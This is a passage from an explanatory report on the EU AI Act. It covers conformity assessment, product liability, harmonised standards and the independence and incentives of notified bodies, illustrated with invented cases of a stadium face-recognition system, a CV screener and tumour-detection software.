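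The database does not include the technical documentation, test data, source code or audit reports, and authorities and notified bodies must protect any trade secrets in them. The Act does not require notified bodies to publish refusals, so the public could see that the stadium system passed without learning that another body had refused it a year earlier. The AI Office, by contrast, must publish its decisions on the systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty.

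### Who answers for a fault

Within the company, accountability starts with the quality management system. Article 17 requires this system to include a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, and the European standard EN 18286 covers these systems. An assessor can pick a real decision, such as the last change to the threshold, and ask who approved it. If emails show that it was someone other than the person named in the responsibility chart, the framework is not working. A framework is also weak if it makes "the engineering team" responsible for everything, because no individual is then accountable.

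Banks and insurers that already follow EU financial rules on internal governance are treated as meeting 10 of the article's 13 points. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

The provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity, even after an outside assessment. The provider must keep the declaration, the technical documentation, the quality management records and the notified body's decisions for ten years after the system goes on the market.

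The provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority. Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. At the stadium, for example, the engineers could not raise the threshold before telling the authorities, because the change might make the problem impossible to reproduce.

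Like market surveillance, these reporting rules work better for accidents than for discrimination. The provider of a biased screening system may sincerely believe it has nothing to report until somebody analyses thousands of applications.

A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the deployers. An authority that finds a breach can order the same steps, normally with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Under Article 82, it can also order action against a system that meets all the requirements but still poses a risk, so even a certified system can be subject to such an order.

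Breaching a provider's main duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the lower figure is the limit, so a small company with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. Giving a notified body or authority false, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The list of breaches that carry the higher fine does not expressly include failure to report an incident, which seems odd. Penalties for that may depend on national law.

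### Why a CE marking is no defence

Fines go to the state, so a person injured by a faulty system must claim damages to be compensated. The main EU law for such claims is changing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected the text in May 2026.

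The directive counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals also treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose the tumour-detection software carries a CE marking and a notified body's number, but misses a tumour because its training data included hardly any patients with breast implants. The marking shows that the manufacturer declared the product compliant, but the court has to decide whether the software offered the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers compliance with safety rules as relevant evidence, alongside other circumstances.

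The directive has a narrow defence based on legal compliance, under which the manufacturer must prove that the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This would help if a law had required the dangerous design. But the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and leaves the design to the provider, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that the Act made it leave out patients with implants.

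If a patient shows that the software violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect, again unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure, subject to protection for trade secrets. The technical documentation is an obvious thing to request, because the file the notified body accepted may contain the patient's best evidence, such as a test report with three implant cases.

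Under the directive, a mistake by a third party, such as the radiologist who should have noticed the tumour, also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A contract cannot limit that liability either. The directive does not list notified bodies among the liable parties.

Some evidence could be gone before a claimant sues. A claimant has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally expires after ten years. The technical documentation should still exist by then, but the logs may not if the hospital kept them for only six months.

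The liability rules start to apply almost a year before the AI Act's requirements apply to Annex III systems, and about 20 months before they apply to AI in products. Until the requirements apply, a claimant cannot use a breach of them to have a defect presumed, though breaches of existing product safety law, such as the rules on medical devices, can have that effect.

The directive will make little difference for many high-risk systems, because it covers only death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not compensate someone merely for losing a job opportunity or being turned away from a football match. A rejected job applicant would have to rely on other law, such as national anti-discrimination rules, and would first need some evidence that the screener had treated her unfairly.

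## Who writes the standards, and how far do they settle what passes?

The Act leaves the meaning of terms such as "appropriate" accuracy to harmonised standards, which private organisations write and the Commission approves. The standards are voluntary, but systems that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, so most providers and notified bodies will probably treat them as mandatory.

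### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. A harmonised standard goes through five stages:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline.
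2. National standards bodies appoint experts to JTC 21, whose working groups write a draft by consensus.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment.
4. The experts revise the draft, the national bodies vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against its request and the Act. If satisfied, it publishes the reference in the Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity begin.

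The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in a February 2026 reply that seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. According to the reply, they explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not write the text or vote.

The Commission plans to use its own staff and a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the final check. The wording of a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. Requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That last criterion cannot apply literally to a quality management standard, because Article 17 is about the company. The Commission has since approved such a standard, so it evidently makes exceptions.

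Even after a standard is approved, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Why most of the standards are late

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, so JTC 21 began working from a legal text that was still changing. The deadline was April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

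The technical board of CEN and CENELEC decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later, CEN and CENELEC agreed on an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the AI standards, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

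ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) records that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. That earlier choice may explain part of the delay. Writing its own text lets the committee follow the Act more closely, but it probably takes longer than adapting an international one.

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC issued the draft in October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a preview from SIST, Slovenia's standards institute. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and referenced in the Official Journal on 14 October.

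EN 18286 took about a year to go from draft to reference. At that pace, any draft sent out for comment after early December 2026 will miss the Annex III deadline of 2 December 2027.

The other main standards were still in development in October 2026. The table takes their titles from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, and matches them to the Act by subject. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

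| Draft | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | 43 |

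The accuracy draft covers systems that interpret images, such as the stadium cameras. The Luxembourg list, which covers only the major projects, includes no European draft on the accuracy of systems that score job applicants. ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems, and it would fit the CV screener better. But it would bring a presumption of conformity only if JTC 21 adopted it and the Commission published its reference.

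The stadium company still needs a notified body even if it follows EN 18286, because that standard covers Article 17 but not the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

Many providers will already know ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, published in December 2023. A company can hire a certifier to confirm that it follows this standard, and might reasonably expect the certificate to count under the Act.

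EN 18286 is narrower in purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system at an organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. It follows the duties in Article 17. In webinar slides, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared some of these duties with what ISO/IEC 42001 offers:

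| Duty under Article 17 | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for compliance, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls that the company selects |
| Data management | Controls that the company selects |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
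| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI sells standards, so it has a commercial reason to stress the need for a new one. But the Commission reached a similar conclusion when it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable.

ISO management standards and the AI Act define risk differently, and the difference is partly about whom the rules protect. The ISO standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on what the organisation wants to achieve, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a CV screener marks down older applicants, its provider could record this under the ISO definition as a risk of lawsuits and lost customers, whereas the Act counts the harm to the applicants even if none of them sues. ISO/IEC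 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, but it leaves them more freedom than the Act does to decide what to do about the results.

Another, simpler legal reason a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity is that the Commission has never published the standard's reference in the Official Journal for the AI Act. The certificate can still be useful. A company that already keeps records of its data and releases will have less to write, and a notified body can use those records as evidence. The notified body would then check what the ISO auditor had no reason to, such as whether anyone at the stadium company knows how to report a serious incident within 15 days.

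### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC reject its request for standards, miss the deadline, do not follow the terms of the request or do too little to address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must expect none within a reasonable period, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as the standards.

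Before adopting common specifications, the Commission must consult an advisory forum and put its draft to a committee of member states. Under the relevant recital (copy by Springlex, 2024), it should also consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard. CEN and CENELEC could plausibly give that reason for a delay to nearly every AI standard.

By August 2025 the missed deadlines gave the Commission a ground to act. *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) had reported in April that the Commission was considering "alternative solutions". In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

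Guidance would help the provider of the CV screener, who has to assess the system alone and needs to know what to look for. It would help the stadium company less, because guidance creates no presumption of conformity and Article 43 does not accept it as a substitute for standards. The company would still need a notified body.

### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

Engineers can calculate how many innocent supporters a club will stop for each banned person it catches, but they have no special authority to decide how many it may stop. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, arguing that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights and are under weak democratic control. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung later criticised the final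 Act on similar grounds, doubting that technical standards and a product-safety procedure could adequately protect those rights.

In September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how providers design high-risk systems and how people use them. The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

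The Commission replied, among other things, that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This explains why industry takes part, but it does not justify keeping the experts' employers secret.

Another reply relies on a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission admits it has no official statistics, and its officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could also include consultants who work for technology companies, one of the complainant's concerns. The figure therefore does not show who has the most influence.

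The Commission's case is stronger when it points to the groups that take part in writing the standards. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standardisation. The one for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, the consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

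Money limits what such groups can do. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' organisation €366,000, and these grants must cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for them to participate. A large company can more easily send an engineer to meetings for three years.

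A final argument is that the Commission reviews each standard before it takes legal effect. The Commission weakened this argument in January 2025 when it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they work (European Commission, 2025). Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. The Commission later replied that the quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the result.

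This review is a safeguard, but it is better at catching legal errors than at settling disputes about values. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law and was properly made. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, many different accuracy requirements would satisfy it, and the committee still chooses among them.

### Who can read the standards?

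Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have brought harmonised standards closer to ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building material in Ireland, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

Two organisations asked the Commission for free copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. Standards bodies normally sell such standards and hold the copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards because they form part of EU law.

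According to the Commission, the right to read a standard applies once its reference is in the Official Journal. A rejected job applicant should therefore now be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286, although shops still sell it. She could not obtain the draft on bias in the same way. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. She will have a right to read the bias standard only after the committee has made its choices. She could comment on the draft during the public enquiry, but she would not know who had argued for a particular clause.

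The Court has not decided whether the public may see the documents behind a standard. European Ombudsman Anjinho made this point in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She also asked the Commission what legal means it had to demand more openness.

The Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the development of EU standards for AI on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of the standards was meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to push for more transparency, which she announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development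 of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to follow these suggestions, and she has no supervisory role over CEN and CENELEC because they are not EU institutions or bodies.

### What a process standard leaves open

Even a complete set of standards might not tell an assessor whether a system is good enough. A standard can prescribe a procedure, a way of measuring or a limit. For the stadium system, invented examples of each might look like this:

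| Type of rule | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A named manager approves a maximum false match rate before the final test | The rate, and how to measure it |
| Measurement | The test applies one threshold to everyone and reports the upper end of the confidence interval | The rate that passes |
| Limit | The system makes no more than one false match in 2 million comparisons | Whether that limit suits a particular club |

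EN 18286 is mainly a standard of the first type. Suppose two companies apply it in full. Both set a limit in advance, test on fresh data, and file a report signed by the responsible manager. One company allows one false match in 2 million comparisons, and the other allows one in 10,000. On a match day with 40,000 visitors and 500 names on the list, the first system could produce about 10 false alerts and the second about 2,000, or one for every 20 visitors. Both companies would have the presumption of conformity for their quality management systems.

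The standard would still have some value because it requires the second company to write down its limit and name the person who approved it, which an assessor or a court could then question. An assessor could also ask how the company had weighed the harm to visitors when it accepted 2,000 false alerts. But EN 18286 covers Article 17, so following it does not show that the system is accurate enough under Article 15.

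The title of the draft on computer vision refers to "evaluation methods", which suggests that it will explain how to test a system but not what result is acceptable. Two laboratories could then get the same false match rate for the stadium system and still disagree about whether it should pass. Such a standard would satisfy the Commission's checklist item on reproducible tests, but it would fit less well with the item on arbitrary choices if the provider could choose any limit it liked.

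A fixed limit is easier to write for a lift door than for face recognition, because a lift door does much the same job in every building. A single limit for face recognition would have to suit a football ground, a casino and a search for a missing child, where a mistake does very different kinds of harm. Standards for particular uses could solve this, but JTC 21 has not finished the general ones. A fixed limit would also strengthen the legitimacy objection, because a private committee would decide how many innocent people a club may stop. If the committee leaves the limit out, the provider sets it, with less scrutiny and a financial interest in the result.

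Of the two, the committee seems the better choice, since it at least has to publish a draft and face comments. Common specifications would be better still for this purpose, because the Commission and the member states are publicly accountable for them. The specifications could set limits for a few sensitive uses and leave the measurement methods to the engineers.

If an accuracy standard set no limit on error rates, the provider of a biometric system could choose its own. Once it had applied this and the other standards in full, it could also assess itself instead of using a notified body. An authority could object that the presumption of conformity covers only what a standard settles, so a standard without a limit leaves open what accuracy is "appropriate". That reading seems right, but it would help only after the system was on sale.

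The Commission could prevent this by publishing the reference with a restriction on the clause that lets providers choose their own limit. The stadium company could then follow the rest of the standard without a notified body, but a notified body would have to judge whether its error rate was acceptable.

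## Who may certify, who pays them and who checks them?

When a standard doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, the notified body has to decide which systems pass. A company that wants to become a notified body must first persuade public authorities that it is competent and independent. The providers it assesses pay its fees.

### From the accreditation body to the provider

A testing company that wants to assess the stadium system would normally start with the national accreditation body, which examines the company's staff and methods against an international standard. According to Jacobs and colleagues, each country has a single such body, a non-profit public authority, and accreditation is the preferred way for a testing company to prove its competence.

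The company then applies to the notifying authority, which is the national authority responsible for assessing, designating and monitoring conformity assessment bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This authority may notify only bodies that meet the requirements of Article 31. Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* lists what the authority must send the Commission and the other member states, including the procedures the body will carry out, the types of AI system it will assess and the proof of its competence.

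Under the AI Act, a member state can let its accreditation body assess and monitor certifiers (Zenner, 2024). This avoids examining the same company twice, but no second body then checks the accreditation body's judgment.

Under Article 35, the Commission gives each notified body a single identification number, even if the body works under several laws, and publishes a list of the bodies and the activities they are authorised to carry out. The number beside a CE marking therefore does not show what the body is competent to assess. A firm that has certified lifts for 20 years would use the same number on the stadium system, so a football club would have to check the list to see whether the firm is authorised to assess such systems.

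*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline for naming their authorities. The few draft plans it found would centralise the notifying authorities.

Germany has instead divided this task among several authorities. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, the authorities that already designate bodies under each product law keep that role, and the Federal Office for Information Security takes on "high-risk AI systems", which presumably means those outside product law. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, already notifies bodies for radio equipment, and its *Notification* explains that it will do the same for AI in that equipment. A German testing company that wants to assess both stadium cameras and X-ray software may therefore deal with two authorities, which could disagree about how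 much its staff need to know. The Bundesnetzagentur has a coordination centre to help the notifying authorities with complex decisions (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

### What Article 31 requires of a notified body

*Article 31*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online copy, sets out the rules in 12 paragraphs. The table lists the main rules with invented examples of breaches.

| Rule | Example of a breach |
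|---|---|
| Independence from the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system | The body owns shares in a rival maker of face recognition |
| No direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems | The body's director also sells the stadium system to clubs |
| No consultancy that might affect its judgement | The body sells the company a plan for passing the assessment |
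| Permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements | The body hires a face-recognition expert for one assessment and has nobody for the later audits |
| Enough knowledge in-house to evaluate work done by outsiders | The body accepts a laboratory's error rates that none of its staff can check |
| Professional secrecy | An assessor describes the network's design to another client |

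The body may still use AI systems it has assessed if it needs them for its own operations. It must also keep up with the relevant standards, either by taking part in the standards organisations or by other means.

The ban on consultancy is hard to apply in borderline cases. A notified body must give reasons for a refusal, so it may tell the stadium company that the file contains no error rates for women. If it also recommended a supplier of photographs and a way to retrain the network, it would later be assessing its own advice.

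The ban on consultancy is harder to apply to corporate groups. It names only the notified body, its top managers and its assessors, while the confidentiality rule in Article 31 mentions subsidiaries and associated bodies. A testing group might try to sell consultancy through a sister company, and the notifying authority would then have to rely on the general duty to safeguard impartiality.

Assessors who are both expert and independent are also hard to find, because many of the people who know face recognition best have built it. Article 31 bars assessors from current development work, but it sets no waiting period for engineers who leave a provider to become assessors, or for assessors who leave to join a provider. It also does not limit how much of a body's income may come from one client. It does not expressly forbid paying assessors a bonus for each certificate, though this would be hard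 to reconcile with the duty of impartiality.

Notified bodies need "appropriate" liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. The article sets no minimum amount. Other law would determine whether a visitor whom the stewards wrongly turned away could claim against the body that certified the system.

### Which accreditation standard fits which task

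Checking a product takes different skills from auditing a company, and accreditation bodies use different standards for each.

| Standard | Who it is for | Use under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Recommended for Annex VII and for most procedures under product law |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | Recommended for several uses of module H, with added product knowledge |
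| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Recommended for three procedures under product law |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Could apply to a laboratory that measures error rates for a notified body |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | None in designation, since ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity |

The recommendations come from the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), which coordinates the national accreditation bodies. They are not binding, but Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor the member states have set a standard for Annex VII. EA chose ISO/IEC 17065 because an Annex VII assessment involves examining the technical documentation as well as auditing the quality management system, and EA counts examining documentation as product certification.

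This distinction matters at the stadium because someone has to judge whether 3,600 comparisons were enough to support the claimed false match rate. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone would not show that an auditor can make that judgement.

Module H, the procedure based on the manufacturer's whole quality system, is an option for some recreational boats and other products. For several uses of Module H, the association recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 and adds that auditors must know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it. This seems too little for a boat with high-risk AI, such as software that steers it away from swimmers, because Article 43(3) also requires the notified body to examine the AI's technical documentation. The same task led the association to prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII.

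Bodies, like products, benefit from a presumption of conformity. If a body meets the designated standard, the Act presumes that it satisfies the requirements for notified bodies that the standard covers. But ISO/IEC 17065 dates from 2012 and applies to certifiers of every kind of product. To judge whether an applicant's staff understand neural networks, an accreditation body needs its own AI experts, whom it has to recruit from the same small pool.

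### One application and 22 codes

The Digital Omnibus made it easier for existing notified bodies to add AI to their work. A body designated under several of the product laws in Section A of Annex I now applies only once for designation under the AI Act, and that designation covers all of those laws. It can reuse the documents and certificates from its earlier designations.

Both newcomers and existing product-law bodies can submit a single application, with a single assessment, under the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for this. Otherwise, the applicant must go through two procedures, although the notifying authorities can draw on the earlier paperwork.

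The new Annex XIV defines what a body is competent to assess through 22 codes:

- Eleven codes cover AI under the product laws, one for each law in Section A.
- Three cover biometrics: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.
- Eight describe the technology. One is for rule-based and search systems, and five are for machine learning, depending on whether the system processes structured data, sound and other signals, text, or images and video, or learns from its environment. The last two are for generative AI and for emerging technologies.

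A body that wants to assess the stadium system would apply for AIB 0201, remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, images and video. For the tumour-detection software it would need the code for medical devices and AIH 0204. The European Union explains in the recitals that the combination is meant to ensure that a body is fully competent for the systems it assesses. This seems sensible, since an assessor can know how a network processes images without knowing how hospitals use X-rays.

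The 14 codes for products and uses and the eight for technologies make 112 combinations. Many of these, such as a cableway safety system that processes text, will rarely occur. But a provider with an unusual product could find that no body is designated for its combination, even if other bodies have spare capacity.

The code for emerging technologies, AIH 0401, covers whatever the other codes leave out, "including Agentic AI". An applicant can show experience with images by presenting past assessments of image systems, but it is less clear how it could prove competence in unspecified technologies. The Commission can reduce this problem by adding more precise codes, a power it holds for a renewable five-year term from 27 July 2026.

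### An interim power with awkward dates

Notified bodies under the Section A product laws may assess high-risk AI for a time without a designation under the AI Act. Article 43(3) requires them to apply for one by 28 January 2028. Until then, they may rely on their existing notification if the authority that granted it has already checked their independence, integrity, competence and staff against four paragraphs of Article 31.

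On a strict reading, few bodies would qualify, because one of the four paragraphs requires staff who know the relevant types of AI. An authority that approved a lift inspector ten years ago had little reason to check for this knowledge.

The power may also run out before manufacturers need it. The recitals describe it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply on 2 August 2028. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but does not expressly end the power on that date. A body still waiting for a decision in August 2028 could therefore argue that it may carry on, though few manufacturers would want their own certificates to depend on that argument.

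The interim power also refers only to the requirements for the AI system, in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. It omits the duty to have a quality management system, which is in Section 3. The omission is probably an oversight, since the same paragraph makes an assessment of the quality management system compulsory, but it gives a cautious body another reason to seek full designation early.

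The interim power covers products but not stand-alone biometric systems, so the stadium company needs a body with full designation under the AI Act.

### Are there enough assessors?

The stadium company may already be too late to get its certificate by 2 December 2027. Some recent assessments of medical devices in Spain have taken 18 months. If the company's assessment took that long, it would have had to apply in June 2026, when the EU had not yet adopted the codes for designating assessors.

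The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) that existing bodies were "neither clearly authorised nor equipped" for the new work. The interim power addresses their authorisation, at least for products, but provides no training. Taylor (2025), in *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*, reported that Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, had similarly warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the Act.

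Medical notified bodies were already short of capacity because of the move to newer device rules. RAPS's *Experts share insights on AI for submissions, conformity assessments* (2026) reports that the lawyer Erik Vollebregt described this bottleneck at a conference in Lisbon in May 2026 and said that the industry and the notified bodies were both trying to cut costs. One response is to use AI in the assessments. The conference panel stressed that whoever uses such a tool remains responsible for the accuracy of its output. A notified body would therefore still need someone who can tell when an AI-written review of a technical file has missed something.

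Technology companies want lighter rules, while testing companies earn money from compulsory assessments. On 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned that AI Act exemptions for medical devices and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning may be justified, but the association's members would also lose business because of the exemptions.

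An invented example shows how quickly capacity runs out. Suppose a notified body has ten qualified assessors who each work 200 days a year. A new assessment takes 60 days, and surveillance takes ten days a year for each certificate. The body could complete 33 assessments in its first year. But if certificates last four years, each one takes 100 days in total, 60 for the assessment and 40 for surveillance. In the long run, the ten assessors can issue only 20 certificates a year and keep 80 in force. A body that accepted 33 new clients every year would have to shorten its audits or fall behind.

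A shortage of notified bodies has mixed effects on how strict they are. A body with a waiting list can refuse a certificate more easily because losing a difficult client matters less. But its notifying authority may hesitate to withdraw its designation if no other body can take over its clients. As more bodies enter the market, the authority can act more freely, but the bodies have to compete harder for providers.

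### When the client pays the certifier

A provider chooses its notified body and pays it, so the body depends for its income on the companies it may have to refuse.

To illustrate the incentive, again with invented figures, suppose the stadium company pays the certification body €80,000 for the first assessment. If the body grants the certificate, it will earn another €95,000 (€15,000 a year for three years of surveillance and €50,000 for a renewal). If it refuses, it keeps the first fee but may lose the later ones, because the company can correct the system and take it to another body.

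Now suppose the body has doubts about the system. If it issues the certificate anyway and the notifying authority finds out, it loses its designation, which would cost it €5 million. Purely financially, leniency pays if

chance of discovery × €5 million < €95,000,

that is, if the chance of discovery is below 1.9%. If the only penalty were some bad publicity that cost €500,000, leniency would pay up to a 19% chance of discovery. Most assessors presumably do not reason like this, and researchers have also studied auditors' incentives in a field experiment. But the calculation shows that supervision depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the penalty. For biased software, whose victims rarely learn enough to complain, that chance may be very low.

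Reputation is a weaker safeguard against careless certification where the law requires a certificate than where certification is voluntary. Testing companies can argue that their reputation is their main asset, since a careless body's certificate would be worthless. That is a good argument when a company buys a voluntary certificate to impress its customers. But where the certificate is mandatory, one from a careless body gives the same access to the EU market as one from a thorough body, at least until an authority intervenes. A provider that mainly wants to start selling therefore has little reason to pay for thoroughness.

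Price competition adds to the pressure. New rules for medical notified bodies will require them to warn manufacturers if costs are likely to rise by more than 10%, and to justify the increase, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The rules on quotations and timelines will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and notified bodies have raised concerns that they may lack the resources to comply. Predictable fees help small companies plan, but if one body quotes for 30 days of work and another for 60, a provider can also see which is likely to look less closely. The AI Act bans providers from applying to several bodies at once, but does not expressly stop them from collecting quotes first.

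### Rotation, assignment, pooled fees and public assessors

**Rotation** would require a provider to change its notified body after a set period, such as one certificate. In the example, the body could no longer hope for the €50,000 renewal, so leniency would become unprofitable at a 0.9% chance of discovery instead of 1.9%. A new assessor might also question things the old one had stopped noticing. But the provider would still choose the successor, and the new body would have to learn the system from the beginning. If only two bodies had the right codes, the provider would alternate between them.

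An authority could assign the certification body instead of letting the provider choose it. The Act already has a version of this for systems that the AI Office supervises. The provider still pays, but the body depends on the Commission for its next assignment. A provider that is refused a certificate cannot then choose a more lenient body for its corrected system. But providers could no longer compare prices, so somebody would have to control the fees, and the authority would need to know which bodies do good work.

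**Pooled fees** would go into a common fund, which would pay the notified body a fixed rate whatever the result. If the provider still chose the body, the body would still want to be chosen, so pooling is useful mainly in combination with assignment. A body that gets the same payment for 20 days of work as for 60 also has a reason to stop after 20.

**Public assessors** do not depend on winning clients. A market surveillance authority already assesses biometric systems for the police, immigration or asylum authorities when these need an outside assessment. This creates a different conflict of interest, because one part of the state judges a system that another part wants to use. The authority may also later have to investigate a system it certified, and finding a fault would mean admitting its own mistake. It must also recruit AI specialists on public salaries.

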